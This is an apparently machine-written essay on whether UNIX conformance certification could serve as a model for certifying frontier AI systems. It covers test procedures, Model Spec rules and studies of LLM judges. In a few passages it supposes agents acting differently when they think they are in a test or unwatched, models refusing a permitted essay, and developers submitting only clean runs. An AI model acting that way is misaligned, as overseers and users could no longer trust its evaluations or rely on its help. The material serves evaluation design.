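# UNIX conformance certification as a model for certifying frontier AI systems

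## What UNIX certification is and why it is proposed as a model for AI

UNIX certification gives a supplier the right to call its operating system UNIX. The Open Group, an industry consortium that owns the UNIX trademark, sets the specification and the tests, and licenses the name only to suppliers whose products pass. The specification mainly helps application developers, because a program written to it should work on any certified system after being recompiled.

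UNIX certification is a candidate model for AI because vendors can use the UNIX name only for products that pass tests. Buyers of the most capable AI systems, and governments worried about those systems, would like a comparable sign of safety that someone other than the developer has checked and that the developer can lose.

### From a body of code to a published specification

Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and others began developing UNIX in 1969 at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. For its first two decades, the name meant a particular body of code that AT&T owned and licensed. Companies and universities adapted or imitated that code, and their versions diverged. The Open Group's *The UNIX® Standard* describes a large number of "look-alike" systems that were often incompatible. A program written for one maker's computer might not run on another's.

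Vendors and users responded by writing down the interfaces (the functions a program can call and the commands a user can type) separately from any one maker's code. AT&T published its own definition in 1985. X/Open, a consortium founded in 1984, issued a series of portability guides. The engineering body IEEE published a standard called POSIX in 1988, which still forms the core of the UNIX specification. In the early 1990s, several large vendors combined this work and added interfaces that a survey of major applications had found in common use. The resulting list, called Spec 1170, had a final count of 1,168 interfaces. The vendors gave it to X/Open in 1993.

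By then AT&T had sold its UNIX business to Novell, a maker of networking software. In 1994 Novell completed the transfer of the trademark to X/Open but kept the code, and that split changed the meaning of "UNIX". X/Open published the Single UNIX Specification the same year, and computers began to carry the new brand in February 1995. In 1996 X/Open merged with another consortium, the Open Software Foundation, to form The Open Group.

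Since then, a system's ancestry has not determined whether it can be called UNIX. IBM's mainframe system OS/390, now z/OS, qualified although it shares no code with AT&T's original. Two Chinese distributions of Linux, Inspur K-UX and Huawei's EulerOS, have also been certified. FreeBSD descends from the version of UNIX developed at Berkeley, but it cannot use the name because nobody has put it through certification.

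### The marks and the specification behind each

According to The Open Group's *The UNIX® Brand and Certification*, a supplier must state which version of the specification its product meets, rather than use "UNIX" alone as the mark, and each version has had its own label. An older label, UNIX 93, predates the Single UNIX Specification and is still used on a few products.

| Mark | Single UNIX Specification | Specification first released | Interfaces |
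|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX 95 | Version 1 | 1994 | 1,168 |
| UNIX 98 | Version 2 | 1997 | 1,434 |
| UNIX 03 | Version 3 | 2002 | 1,742 |
| UNIX V7 | Version 4 (now in its 2018 edition) | 2008 | 1,833 |
| none yet | Version 5 | 2024 edition | |

Version 5 is the current specification, but The Open Group's list of marks ends at UNIX V7, so a supplier cannot certify a product against the current text. UNIX V7 requires a compiler for the 1999 edition of the C programming language, under the command name c99. According to The Open Group's *The Single UNIX Specification*, Version 5 drops that command and defines one called c17 for a later edition. A programmer who relies on c17 therefore cannot tell from a UNIX V7 certificate whether a system provides it.

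### Who is on the register

The Open Group's public register of certified products has become short. IBM's AIX holds the only entry under the newest mark. The Open Group's *UNIX V7* entry, dated 30 September 2020, covers AIX "7.2 TL5 (or later)" on IBM's POWER processors. "Or later" extends the entry to releases that did not exist in 2020, because IBM promised that they would conform too.

The other certifications are older. The Open Group registered Hewlett Packard Enterprise's HP-UX under UNIX 03 in February 2007, and HPE stopped supporting it at the end of 2025. IBM's z/OS and UnixWare are certified only to UNIX 95. The Open Group registered UnixWare in May 2003 under the name of a previous owner, the SCO Group. UnixWare's sister product, OpenServer, is certified to UNIX 93.

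Until this autumn, the best-known certified UNIX was Apple's macOS. Apple first certified it in October 2007 and certified every later release except one, up to macOS 26 Tahoe, which The Open Group's *UNIX 03* entry dated to 29 August 2025. In mid-October 2026 the German site MacTechNews, in *macOS nicht mehr „zertifiziertes UNIX“?*, reported that macOS 27 was missing from the register, while macOS 26 was still listed under UNIX 03. It suggested that certification might be delayed, since Apple had just reworked the system to drop Intel processors. A few days later Holwerda (2026), in *Apple stops pretending macOS is UNIX*, found that the macOS 26 entry was gone too. He concludes that Apple got tired of paying staff to do the work, but this is a guess, since he cites no statement from the company. Apple could still certify macOS again. Holwerda had long considered the certificate meaningless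 because it depended on changes to macOS that users do not make.

### The path to the mark

A supplier starts from the Product Standard, The Open Group's document that states which specifications a product must meet and which tests it must pass for a given mark. The Open Group's *UNIX V7* standard has four compulsory parts, covering system calls and libraries, commands and utilities, the C language, and terminal interfaces. The supplier signs a trademark licence and fills in a Conformance Statement, a public document that names the product, its optional features and the exact configuration tested. It then runs the prescribed test suites itself and sends the full output to The Open Group, which acts as certification authority, the body that checks the evidence and grants or refuses certification. The Open Group calls such evidence an Indicator of Compliance, because a pass suggests that the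 product conforms, meaning that it does what the specification requires, but does not prove it. In the licence, the supplier warrants that the product conforms, including in respects not covered by the tests. According to The Open Group's (2015) guide for suppliers, a complete application gets an answer within 25 working days, after which the product goes on the register. A company preparing a launch can ask for up to six months of confidentiality. Certification lasts for a fixed period, after which the supplier must renew it.

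### Testing, certification and their neighbours

In debates about checking AI systems, people use several terms from conformity assessment, often loosely. The terms differ mainly in who does the checking and what the checker attests to.

*Testing* means running a procedure on a product and recording what happens. When IBM runs the prescribed test suites on AIX, it gets a log of results, but someone must still decide what IBM can claim from them. *Certification* is a formal statement by a body other than the supplier that a product meets stated requirements, such as the certificate The Open Group issued for AIX in 2020.

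An *audit* is an examination of records or practices against set criteria. The Open Group audits when it reviews the test logs a supplier has uploaded, which it can do without running any tests itself. *Accreditation* is an authority's confirmation that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its job. The Open Group does something similar in some of its other programmes, where its *Verification Entity Recognition Agreement* (2024) sets the terms on which it recognises outside organisations as verifiers. The UNIX scheme does not use outside verifiers because suppliers test their own products.

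In a *supplier's declaration*, the maker alone states that the requirements are met. For example, OpenChain, a Linux Foundation project, announces companies, such as Vaultr, that have "self-certified" to ISO/IEC 5230, an international standard for handling open-source licences. Although this is called certification, it is a supplier's declaration because no outside body signs it.

In UNIX certification, the supplier tests its product, The Open Group audits the results and certifies the product, and the licence adds a declaration that the supplier can be held to. An AI developer that publishes results from its own safety evaluations has done the testing and perhaps made a declaration. If an outside laboratory repeats the evaluations, the evidence improves, but the system is not certified until some body states that it meets a written requirement.

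### Why anyone would borrow the scheme for AI

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Today's systems combine a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with the instructions, filters and tools around it. With the right tools, such a system can work as an agent that runs code, searches files or makes payments with little supervision.

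Such a system is *learned*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules its makers wrote. Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on some measure. In a UNIX system, a programmer wrote the code behind each function, so if a function returns the wrong error, someone can find the faulty lines and correct them. A language model has no line of code that makes it refuse to help someone make a poison, and researchers can still only partly work out from the numbers why it refuses.

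UNIX certification depends on what a product does, regardless of how its maker built it, which is how a mainframe system with no AT&T code came to be certified. This is a point in favour of the approach for AI, because a certifier who cannot determine a model's behaviour by examining its internals would also have to judge the model by what it does.

The more general case for AI certificates is that a developer knows far more about its system than a customer or a regulator can find out. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, argue that a certificate can narrow that gap and give developers a reason to follow the principles they have announced. Arnold, Bellamy, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *FactSheets*, also address a lack of trust, but propose the lighter remedy of a standard supplier's declaration for AI services, covering matters such as performance, safety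 and security. The Conformance Statement in the UNIX scheme is similar, but a certification authority reviews it.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) proposed an American government agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers and sellers of certified systems would face only limited liability for harm. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for damage even if nobody showed negligence.

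Other schemes could serve as a model, but the UNIX scheme is already worked out in detail and has been in use for three decades. It needs no new statute, because trademark law already lets an owner stop others from using its name. A purchasing department can write "UNIX 03" into a tender without working through the 3,700 or so pages of specification, and The Open Group's *UNIX® Certification Program* presents this as one of the main benefits. By the end of 2001, on The Open Group's own figures, purchases that referred to the brand had passed $25 billion. A government that buys AI systems could use an AI mark the same way, which would give developers a commercial reason to seek it before any law required them to.

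The model is open to doubt even apart from its technical problems, because a voluntary mark lasts only as long as suppliers think it is worth the trouble. Linux spread across the industry although hardly any of its distributions were certified, and Apple's customers do not seem to have bought Macs for the certificate. Suppliers would probably not maintain an AI mark that buyers did not demand, so Scherer's link between certification and liability, or a rule about public purchasing, may matter more than the design of the tests.

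Cihon and colleagues argue that AI technology changes fast enough for technical criteria to become outdated, so they would put more weight on durable requirements for the organisation, such as ethics training for developers. The UNIX scheme instead certifies the product. Its record gives their concern some support, because the newest mark still refers to a version of the specification first released in 2008, and operating system interfaces change far more slowly than AI models.

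Buyers can also take the mark to mean more than it certifies. On its page about the certification programme, The Open Group promises that buying certified systems "ensures the highest level of availability, scalability, and maintainability". But the specification sets no uptime target and, by The Open Group's own account, leaves out system management. A certified system may well be reliable, but the certificate is poor evidence of it. An AI mark containing the word "safe" would invite even greater exaggeration, so buyers would need to know exactly which requirements the word stood for.

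## What the specification promises: system calls compared with rules for AI behaviour

The UNIX specification consists mostly of *interface contracts*. An interface contract is a rule that if a program calls a certain function with certain inputs while the system is in a certain state, the function shall return a specified result or error.

The wording below comes from the 2024 edition, which is newer than any current UNIX mark. The older edition that UNIX V7 is based on has the same core rules for the example function.

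### The words that create obligations

A few words with fixed meanings make a contract binding, and The Open Group (2024) defines them in the introduction to the standard's main text. Its reference page for the function that opens files, *open, openat*, uses all of those listed in the table.

| Word | What the maker of the system must do | What a programmer can rely on | Example from `open()` |
|---|---|---|---|
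| shall | Provide the behaviour | The behaviour | Fail if a program demands a new file and the file already exists |
| may | Nothing, because the behaviour is optional | Nothing | Report an error when the flags have an invalid value |
| implementation-defined | Choose a behaviour and document it | The documented behaviour, on that system only | What the flag for emptying a file does to unusual types of file |
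| unspecified | Choose any behaviour, with no duty to document it | Nothing, although the call is valid | What happens if a program sets bits other than the permission bits on a new file |
| undefined | Nothing, because the call is invalid | Nothing, so the program should avoid the call | Using the flag `O_EXCL` without the flag `O_CREAT` |

Unspecified and undefined behaviour are easy to confuse. In the rationale published with the standard, The Open Group distinguishes them by how a programmer should treat them. A program can safely encounter unspecified behaviour as long as it does not depend on the outcome, but it should avoid undefined behaviour altogether.

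Under the rationale, behaviour in cases the text never mentions also counts as "unspecified", although readers tend to assume that a standard forbids whatever it does not describe. An operating system that does something bizarre in an unmentioned case therefore still conforms. That is tolerable for UNIX, because programmers can keep to the cases the text covers. It would be a poor default for a safety standard, because the AI behaviour that worries people most is often behaviour that nobody thought to list.

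### One contract in detail: creating a file that must not exist

A program calls `open()` with a file name and a set of flags. If the call succeeds, the program gets a number that it uses to read or write the file. The flag `O_CREAT` makes the system create the file if it does not exist. Adding `O_EXCL` makes the call fail if the file already exists.

Programs use this pair of flags to avoid interfering with each other. In an example on the reference page, a program that needs to change the system password file first tries to create a lock file, `/etc/ptmp`. If the call fails, the program treats this as a sign that someone else is already updating the passwords, and exits.

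The rule for an existing file translates directly into a test:

1. Create an ordinary file that the test program has permission to write.
2. Call `open()` on that file for writing, with `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL`.
3. Check that the call returns −1 and sets the error code to `EEXIST`.
4. Check that the call has not created or modified any file.

The permission in step 1 matters because the page lists another error, `EACCES`, for an existing file that the program is not allowed to write to. Without that permission, both errors would apply and the tester could not require a specific one.

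A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether an observed result is right or wrong. Here the oracle only has to compare a return value and an error code with the ones in the contract, so two laboratories that ran this test on the same system would reach the same verdict. Much of the successful case is just as easy to check. For example, the new file must belong to the user on whose behalf the program runs, and a tester can work out its permissions in advance with a short calculation.

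Another promise in the same contract is much harder to test. The system must check whether the file exists and, if not, create it in a single indivisible step, called an *atomic* operation, even when other threads (strands of a program that run at the same time) make the same kind of call. If the check and the creation were separate steps, program A could look for the lock file and find none, and program B could do the same before A created it. Both would then create the file, proceed as if they held the lock, and start rewriting the passwords.

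A tester can only try to make two threads both succeed in creating the same file. The test starts many threads at once, has them all try to create the file, counts the successes, and repeats the race as often as time allows. Two successes in one round prove a fault, but a single success in every round is only weak evidence of conformance, because the moment when the fault can occur may be extremely short and may arise only under a particular load. A fault that appears on average once in a million rounds has about a 37% chance of staying hidden through a million rounds.

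An undated forum post, *shm_open and O_EXCL*, describes what such a fault looks like from outside. A user was testing a related function, which creates shared memory, on the operating system QNX, and found that more than one thread would "once in a while" succeed. This is one user's unconfirmed report, and the behaviour may not have broken any guarantee, because the documentation the user quoted guaranteed atomicity only between processes (separate running programs) and not between threads. The contract for `open()` covers threads, so the same behaviour there would be a breach.

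An engineer can also get evidence about an operating system by reading its code to see whether anything stops a second thread from getting in between the check and the creation. UNIX certification does not require this, but a supplier can do it before signing a warranty that covers more than the tests do. The developer of a language model has no equivalent passage of code to read.

### What a certified system can get wrong without breaking a contract

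The specification has some simple omissions. The page for `open()` sets no time limit for opening an ordinary file, and where it requires certain calls to return "without delay", it gives no figure. The specification also leaves out administration, and The Open Group explains in its introduction that the text has no concept of "root", the all-powerful administrator account on real UNIX systems. Every working system needs administration and start-up facilities, so every certified system contains parts that the specification does not govern.

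The specification partly covers security. For example, when a program requires `open()` to create a new file, the call must fail if the file name is a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another name. Otherwise, according to the reference page, an ordinary user could plant a link that makes a privileged program create a file in a system directory. Such rules help programmers write secure applications, but they do not guarantee that the system itself is free of security holes.

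Shellshock, a serious flaw in the widely used shell bash, became public in September 2014. A shell is a program that reads and runs commands. Programs pass settings to one another in environment variables, strings of the form name=value. If a value looked like the definition of a shell function, bash read the definition and then ran any commands that came after it. Some web servers copied parts of incoming requests into environment variables, so an attacker could run commands on those servers by sending a web request.

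Apple's OS X (now macOS) included bash and carried the UNIX 03 mark. The flaw was about 25 years old by then, so several releases had passed certification with it. Bash arguably violated the specification, because a conforming shell should have kept the string as an ordinary value. If so, the test suites missed the violation. Either way, certification did not protect Apple's customers from this attack.

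Many systems hold recent changes in temporary memory and write them to disk later, so a power cut can destroy changes that a program had treated as saved. In the specification's rationale, The Open Group describes a user who creates a file and then records this in a second file. After a crash, the note may survive even though the first file is lost. The rationale leaves it to the purchaser to find out how well a given system guards against this.

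Programs can reduce the risk by calling `fsync()`, which requests the transfer of a file's data to the storage device and waits until the transfer is complete. But the standard lets each implementation define the nature of the transfer, and it makes a stronger guarantee optional for suppliers. According to Apple's manual, `fsync()` on macOS moves the data to the drive, but the drive may keep it in its own temporary memory and write it out of order. A program that needs a stronger guarantee has to make a separate request, `F_FULLFSYNC`, which tells the drive to write out the data held in that memory. A database that relied on `fsync()` alone could therefore lose a customer's order on a certified Mac without Apple having broken the contract.

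A standard for the interface through which programs call an AI model could copy the UNIX approach almost unchanged, but it would guarantee little more than that a well-formed request gets a well-formed answer. It would not cover what the answer will contain or what an agent will do with its tools, which are the important things that buyers and governments want to know.

### Behaviour specifications

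The nearest AI equivalent of the UNIX specification is a *behaviour specification*, a developer's published account of how its AI model should act. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's own version a "formal framework for model behavior". "Formal" here means official, since the text is ordinary prose. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), consisted of direct instructions to the model, apart from an overview meant mainly for human readers.

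OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A "chain of command" determines which instruction takes precedence when instructions conflict.

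Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this hierarchy essentially unchanged between the old and new texts. Root-level rules come only from the Model Spec. A user can explicitly override a user-level rule, and guidelines are weak defaults that can be overridden even without an explicit instruction. This ranking is one of the most useful parts of the document for a certifier, because it establishes which rule should prevail when two conflict. OpenAI also dates each version, so a certificate could name the text of 29 October 2026, as a tender names UNIX 03.

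Other features make the document a poor basis for a certificate. OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A supplier that wrote this about its operating system could hardly sign The Open Group's warranty. The October revision also removed most of the detailed style guidance, which may improve the models, but rules about length and format are among the easiest to check. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. A certifier would need examples of difficult cases to find out where a rule stops applying.

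Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is even less like a contract. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the difference has, if anything, grown. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 mostly explains values and the reasons for them, and relies on Claude to weigh them in each case. It also includes a short list of things Claude must never do. A certifier could try to write tests for that list, but would struggle to define what it means to fail a test of good character.

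### Trying to write one rule as a contract

One root-level rule in the new Model Spec looks like a promising candidate. In the wording Mowshowitz quotes, the model should treat any "side effects" as real, and the only exception is for cases where someone has "explicitly instructed" it to do something else. The rule applies even when a task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. It guards against an agent deleting somebody's files because it concluded it was only in a test.

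The smallest problem is the word "should", which in the UNIX specification marks a recommendation that a system can ignore and still conform. OpenAI uses "should" even in root-level rules, so a certifier would have to change it to "shall".

"Explicitly instructed" does not specify who can give the instruction. A user or developer presumably can. But an agent may also find a file containing the sentence "all data in this folder is fake", and a contract would have to state whether that counts as an instruction.

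"Side effects" is broader still. Deleting a file is a side effect, but so is sending an email, running up a bill for rented computers, or slowing down a server that other people use. A tester has to know which of these to record. The chapter *ODP approach to conformance*, part of an international reference model for distributed computing, requires the maker of a product to state what each term in the specification corresponds to in the real world. The tester then uses those statements to interpret the observations. An AI developer knows its own system well enough to do this, but it also has a reason to define "side effects" narrowly, since that makes the test easier to pass. The certification authority would therefore have to approve the definition.

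The words "treat as real" are the hardest to turn into a test, because they concern what the model would have done if it had believed something else, which no single run can reveal. A tester could give the agent each task twice, once plainly and once with hints that the environment is a simulation, and compare its actions. With this approach, called metamorphic testing, the tester does not need to know the right action, only whether the hints changed what the agent did. But an agent that deleted files carelessly in both versions would pass. A language model may also respond differently to the same input, so the tester would have to compare how often the agent takes each action over many runs.

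A much narrower rule avoids most of these problems:

> If the user has named a working folder and has not permitted changes elsewhere, the agent shall not alter or delete any file outside that folder. If the task requires such a change, the agent shall stop and name the file.

A tester can check the first sentence by comparing the disk before and after the task, which is about as mechanical as checking for `EEXIST`. The tester can script the user's messages, so there is no doubt about what the user permitted. The second sentence is a little harder to check, but a simple program could look for the file's name in the agent's final message.

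However, this rule covers little of what an agent might do. An agent that emptied the user's bank account would satisfy it, and so would one that never did any work. Certifiers could usefully add rules for payments, emails and so on, but the list would still fall short of OpenAI's general instruction. It would also omit situations nobody had anticipated, which is the reason OpenAI gives for wanting models to use judgement.

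*ODP approach to conformance* describes the same trade-off for software in general. The more abstract a specification is, the more a tester must interpret it to establish that a product meets it. A standard for the shapes of letters allows detailed checks, whereas rules for screen layout are more abstract. According to the chapter, testers probably cannot test very abstract specifications directly at a reasonable cost.

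### How well models follow the documents, and how far judges agree

If a rule stays broad, someone has to judge each response. Human experts are slow and expensive, so researchers often use other language models as judges. Two studies from 2025 did this on a large scale. They used earlier versions of the documents and models that developers have since replaced, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026 but more useful for assessing the method.

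*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models meet their own developers' published standards. The researchers split three documents into statements: 46 from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from Google's DeepMind. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, generated test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 for each statement, or 2,360 in all. They collected answers from 16 models by six developers and had language models judge whether each answer adhered to the statement.

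The main measure used each developer's own model as the judge, because a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's rules when judged this way. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, where 1 would mean that every answer complied. Scores averaged over judges from all three companies were similar, which makes it less likely that each model rated its own developer's answers too generously.

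The researchers deliberately chose prompts that drew out both good and bad answers, so these numbers are not failure rates for ordinary use. The comparison between companies is also weak, because each company's models were judged against a different document, and Google's was a set of rules from 2022 for a system other than the Gemini models in the study.

How easily a rule can be evaluated depends heavily on its wording. One rule in OpenAI's document required most refusals to be about a sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. Ahmed and colleagues found it straightforward to evaluate. In their example, all the judges agreed that GPT-4.1 complied and that models from two other companies, which gave longer refusals, did not.

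The other rule required the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Most models scored badly. In one case, the judge marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judge followed the rule's narrow language and missed its spirit. The judge was right on a literal reading, though, and a UNIX tester would be expected to read a contract literally. The fault was in the rule, which required something its writers probably did not want. A certificate based on it would have rewarded models for being less helpful in an emergency.

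Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such weak points. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. This produced over 410,000 scenarios. One asked for a short story that made shoplifting by two 14-year-olds exciting, with no moral lesson. The researchers gave the scenarios to twelve leading models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. Widely spread scores meant the models disagreed about what to do.

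Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) then checked responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge read the entire document, the request and the response. A response failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, all five models passed in 76.1% and all five failed in 1.1%. In 1,000 scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another, all five passed in only 17.9% and all five failed in 5.1%.

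When five varied answers all fail, Zhang and colleagues suspect a fault in the specification, since there may be no answer that would pass. In some of their cases, a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has a legitimate use in research. Giving the information breaks the safety rules, but refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions. *ODP approach to conformance* lists an inconsistent specification among the reasons a test can fail, and comments that "this should not occur".

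Sometimes the models are more likely to be at fault. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the document stated that no topic was off limits. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, described one section as covering all the reasons for which its models should refuse a request. If a certifier took that literally, any refusal for another reason would be a breach, much as returning the wrong error code is for `open()`. Zhang and colleagues see the vaccine case as a conflict with the document's principles on factual accuracy, so even here it is debatable whether the models were at fault.

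For certification, the figures on the judges matter more than those on the models. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, but judges who failed responses at random, at the same overall rate, would agree about 52% of the time. The three judges scored 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

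The rule for combining the judges' verdicts also makes a large difference. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough to fail a response. A certification authority could therefore change this failure rate about fivefold without changing the specification or the product.

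According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the judges' disagreements came from different readings of the text, not carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. The judge o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it unreliable. Both readings are reasonable, and the document did not settle which was correct. No judge was consistently stricter than the others, so a certifier could not fix the problem by adjusting for severity.

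Newer models are probably better judges and may agree more often. But when a text supports two readings, even a better judge cannot determine from the text alone which one is correct, so someone with authority over the document has to choose.

### Certification by expert judgement

Other fields often certify against vague standards. In Britain, an auditor states whether a company's accounts give a "true and fair view", a phrase that the law does not define. Driving examiners decide whether a learner has driven dangerously. Neither judgement can be checked mechanically, yet people still find audited accounts and driving licences useful. On this view, it would be unfair to demand a precision from AI certification that only programming interfaces can offer.

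This is a good reply, but those fields rely on more than the wording of their standards. Examiners train on the same cases, and supervisors check their marking. Accountants have detailed rules and a long record of past decisions, and an auditor who signs carelessly can face a lawsuit or lose the right to practise. An AI scheme could similarly attach decided cases to each rule, send difficult responses to a human panel, and regularly check the AI judges against the panel's verdicts. As a starting point, Zhang and colleagues suggest using disagreements between judges to find the passages that need a clearer definition or another example.

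The volume of work is a bigger difference. An auditor forms one opinion on a set of accounts and can spend weeks on it. An AI certifier would have to judge thousands of responses for each new model, so AI judges would do most of the marking, and the meaning of the certificate would depend partly on their reliability. A certifier could require independent judges to give the same verdict on, say, 95% of a fresh set of responses before a rule enters the standard. The rule on short refusals might have met that bar, but the 2025 Model Spec as a whole would not have, since agreement was 68% to 77% on deliberately difficult cases. The panel would also have to read the judges' reasons, because several judges could agree on a verdict as perverse as the one on CPR.

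## How the UNIX conformance tests are run and how disputed results are settled

When a product fails a UNIX conformance test, the supplier can fix it or argue that the specification is ambiguous, the test is wrong, or the fault is too small to matter. An AI certifier would hear the same arguments, probably more often, since even leading models give different answers about whether a response complies with a behaviour specification.

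### From application to certificate

In its guide to UNIX V7 certification, The Open Group (2015) advises suppliers to run the test suites as part of their own quality checks before they apply, and to report any test that seems wrong. The formal process then goes as follows:

1. The supplier submits its Conformance Statements, the registration forms and a form defining the *test campaign*, which is the set of suites and procedures that apply to this product.
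2. The Open Group checks the papers and confirms the campaign within six working days.
3. The supplier obtains the currently authorised version of each suite and runs it from start to finish without interruption.
4. It uploads the full *journals*, the logs in which the suites record every result. For each failure, it adds a reference to a ruling that excuses it.
5. The Open Group audits the journals and confirms certification within 25 working days of receiving a complete application. If something is missing, the supplier has 60 calendar days to resubmit, and its fee covers one such round of corrections.

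The campaign draws on the suites below. The descriptions follow The Open Group's *UNIX System Test Suites*.

| Suite | What it tests |
|---|---|
| VSX4 | Core operating system functions, such as creating and renaming files |
| VSX5 | Additions from the 1999 C standard, large files, multi-byte characters and dynamic linking |
| VSU5 | UNIX extensions, including network connections |
| VSTH | Threads |
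| VSRT | Realtime functions |
| VSC5 | Commands and utilities |
| CVSA or CVS | The C compiler (the supplier chooses between suites from two companies, Perennial and Plum Hall) |

For terminal interfaces, the supplier can choose "hard" or "soft" conformance. According to The Open Group's *UNIX 03 Testing Checklist*, hard conformance requires VSU5 results, while soft conformance requires no test evidence, only a completed Conformance Statement.

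The older UNIX 98 mark involved about 35,000 tests, according to The Open Group's *Open Brand Certification Frequently Asked Questions* (2012). That is roughly 24 for each interface in the specification. A full run for UNIX certification might take three days to a week, and a supplier that fixes a bug partway through has to start again.

The rule against interruptions is useful because one test can affect the result of another. In The Open Group's public index of disputes, *List PRs Results*, a supplier describes a test that failed in the full run but passed on its own. The Open Group decided that the test was at fault. But if suppliers could assemble a journal from separate runs, it could also miss real faults that appear only after other tests have run.

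The test suites keep changing. According to The Open Group's *Test Suites* (2026), a new release of VSX4 came out on 17 February 2026, and suppliers could use the previous one until 17 August. Three of the suites had a mode called UNIXV8, presumably for a future mark based on Version 5 of the specification, but The Open Group had not yet approved the mode for certification.

### What the result codes mean

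A test can end in more ways than pass or fail. The Open Group sorts the possible results into two groups.

| Result | What happened | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The test ran to the end without any problem | Pass |
| Warning | The behaviour is acceptable, but a later edition of the standard may change the requirement | Pass |
| FIP ("further information provided") | Someone has to check the output by hand | Pass, once the supplier signs it off |
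| Unsupported | The product lacks an optional feature | Pass |
| Not in use | The test does not apply in this mode, or another version of it ran instead | Pass |
| Untested | Nobody has written a test for the feature, or the system lacks an optional facility that the test needs | Pass |
| Fail | The interface did not behave as expected | Fail |
| Uninitiated | The test never started | Fail |
| Unresolved | The test started but did not reach a verdict | Fail |
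| Unreported | A major error occurred while the tests were running | Fail |

Counting "unsupported" as a pass makes sense, because the supplier never promised the optional feature. Counting "untested" as a pass is harder to defend, because a journal can be free of failures even though nobody checked some of the requirements, and a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell how many.

Under the UNIX rule, a requirement that has no test cannot produce a failure, which would be a serious weakness in AI certification. Suppose a safety standard contained 300 requirements and only 200 of them had tests. A system that passed all 200 would have no failures, although a third of the standard would have had no effect on the result. That third would probably include the requirements that are hardest to test, such as those about what an agent does when it believes nobody is watching. An AI certificate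 should therefore list untested requirements separately.

The UNIX scheme counts an unresolved test against the supplier until it has an accepted explanation, so the supplier gains nothing from a crash. This rule is worth copying for AI agents, whose trials often break down because a tool times out or the agent gives up before reaching the part the trial is meant to test. If testers discard those runs, the score covers only the runs that went smoothly.

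### Self-testing under audit

Suppliers used to have an alternative to testing under audit. The Open Group's *The Open Brand Trademark License Agreement (TMLA)* (1998) let them submit results from a laboratory that The Open Group recognised, which halved the registration fee. The Open Group's testing rules of that period required these laboratories to meet ISO Guide 25, an international standard concerned with repeatable testing. The Open Group audited about 5% of their reports, compared with 80% to 100% of reports from other test facilities. The licence barred both parties from publishing the laboratory's name or type, so customers were not supposed to know which kind of facility had tested a product.

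In a later version of the rules, The Open Group left out the passage on laboratories and asked only for a test report from the supplier. The auditor compares this report with the Conformance Statement. For example, if the supplier claims an optional feature, the journals should show that the tests for it ran.

An auditor can detect a missing suite or an unexplained failure this way, but will find it much harder to tell from a log whether the supplier tested the product it will sell. For that, the scheme relies on the supplier's warranty and on a rule that the Conformance Statement must describe the tested configuration in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results.

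Self-testing also lets a supplier run the suites as often as it likes and submit only a clean run. This does little harm for UNIX, because most operating system functions that fail a test once will fail it every time. It would matter much more for AI, because a language model may respond differently each time. If an agent had a 50% chance of getting through a suite without a failure, a developer that ran the suite five times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one clean run. An AI certification authority would therefore have to make developers register each formal run in advance and submit every journal, or run the tests itself.

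### Three ways past a failed test

A supplier with a failed test first searches The Open Group's database for an existing ruling that covers it. If there is none, it files a *problem report*. The Open Group's *The Open Brand Problem Reporting and Interpretations System* describes three rulings that let certification go ahead. (A rarely used fourth category covers faults in the certification system itself.)

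| Ruling | What The Open Group accepts | Who can use it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The specification is ambiguous or mistaken | Any supplier | Permanently for that specification, or until another standards body rules on its own text |
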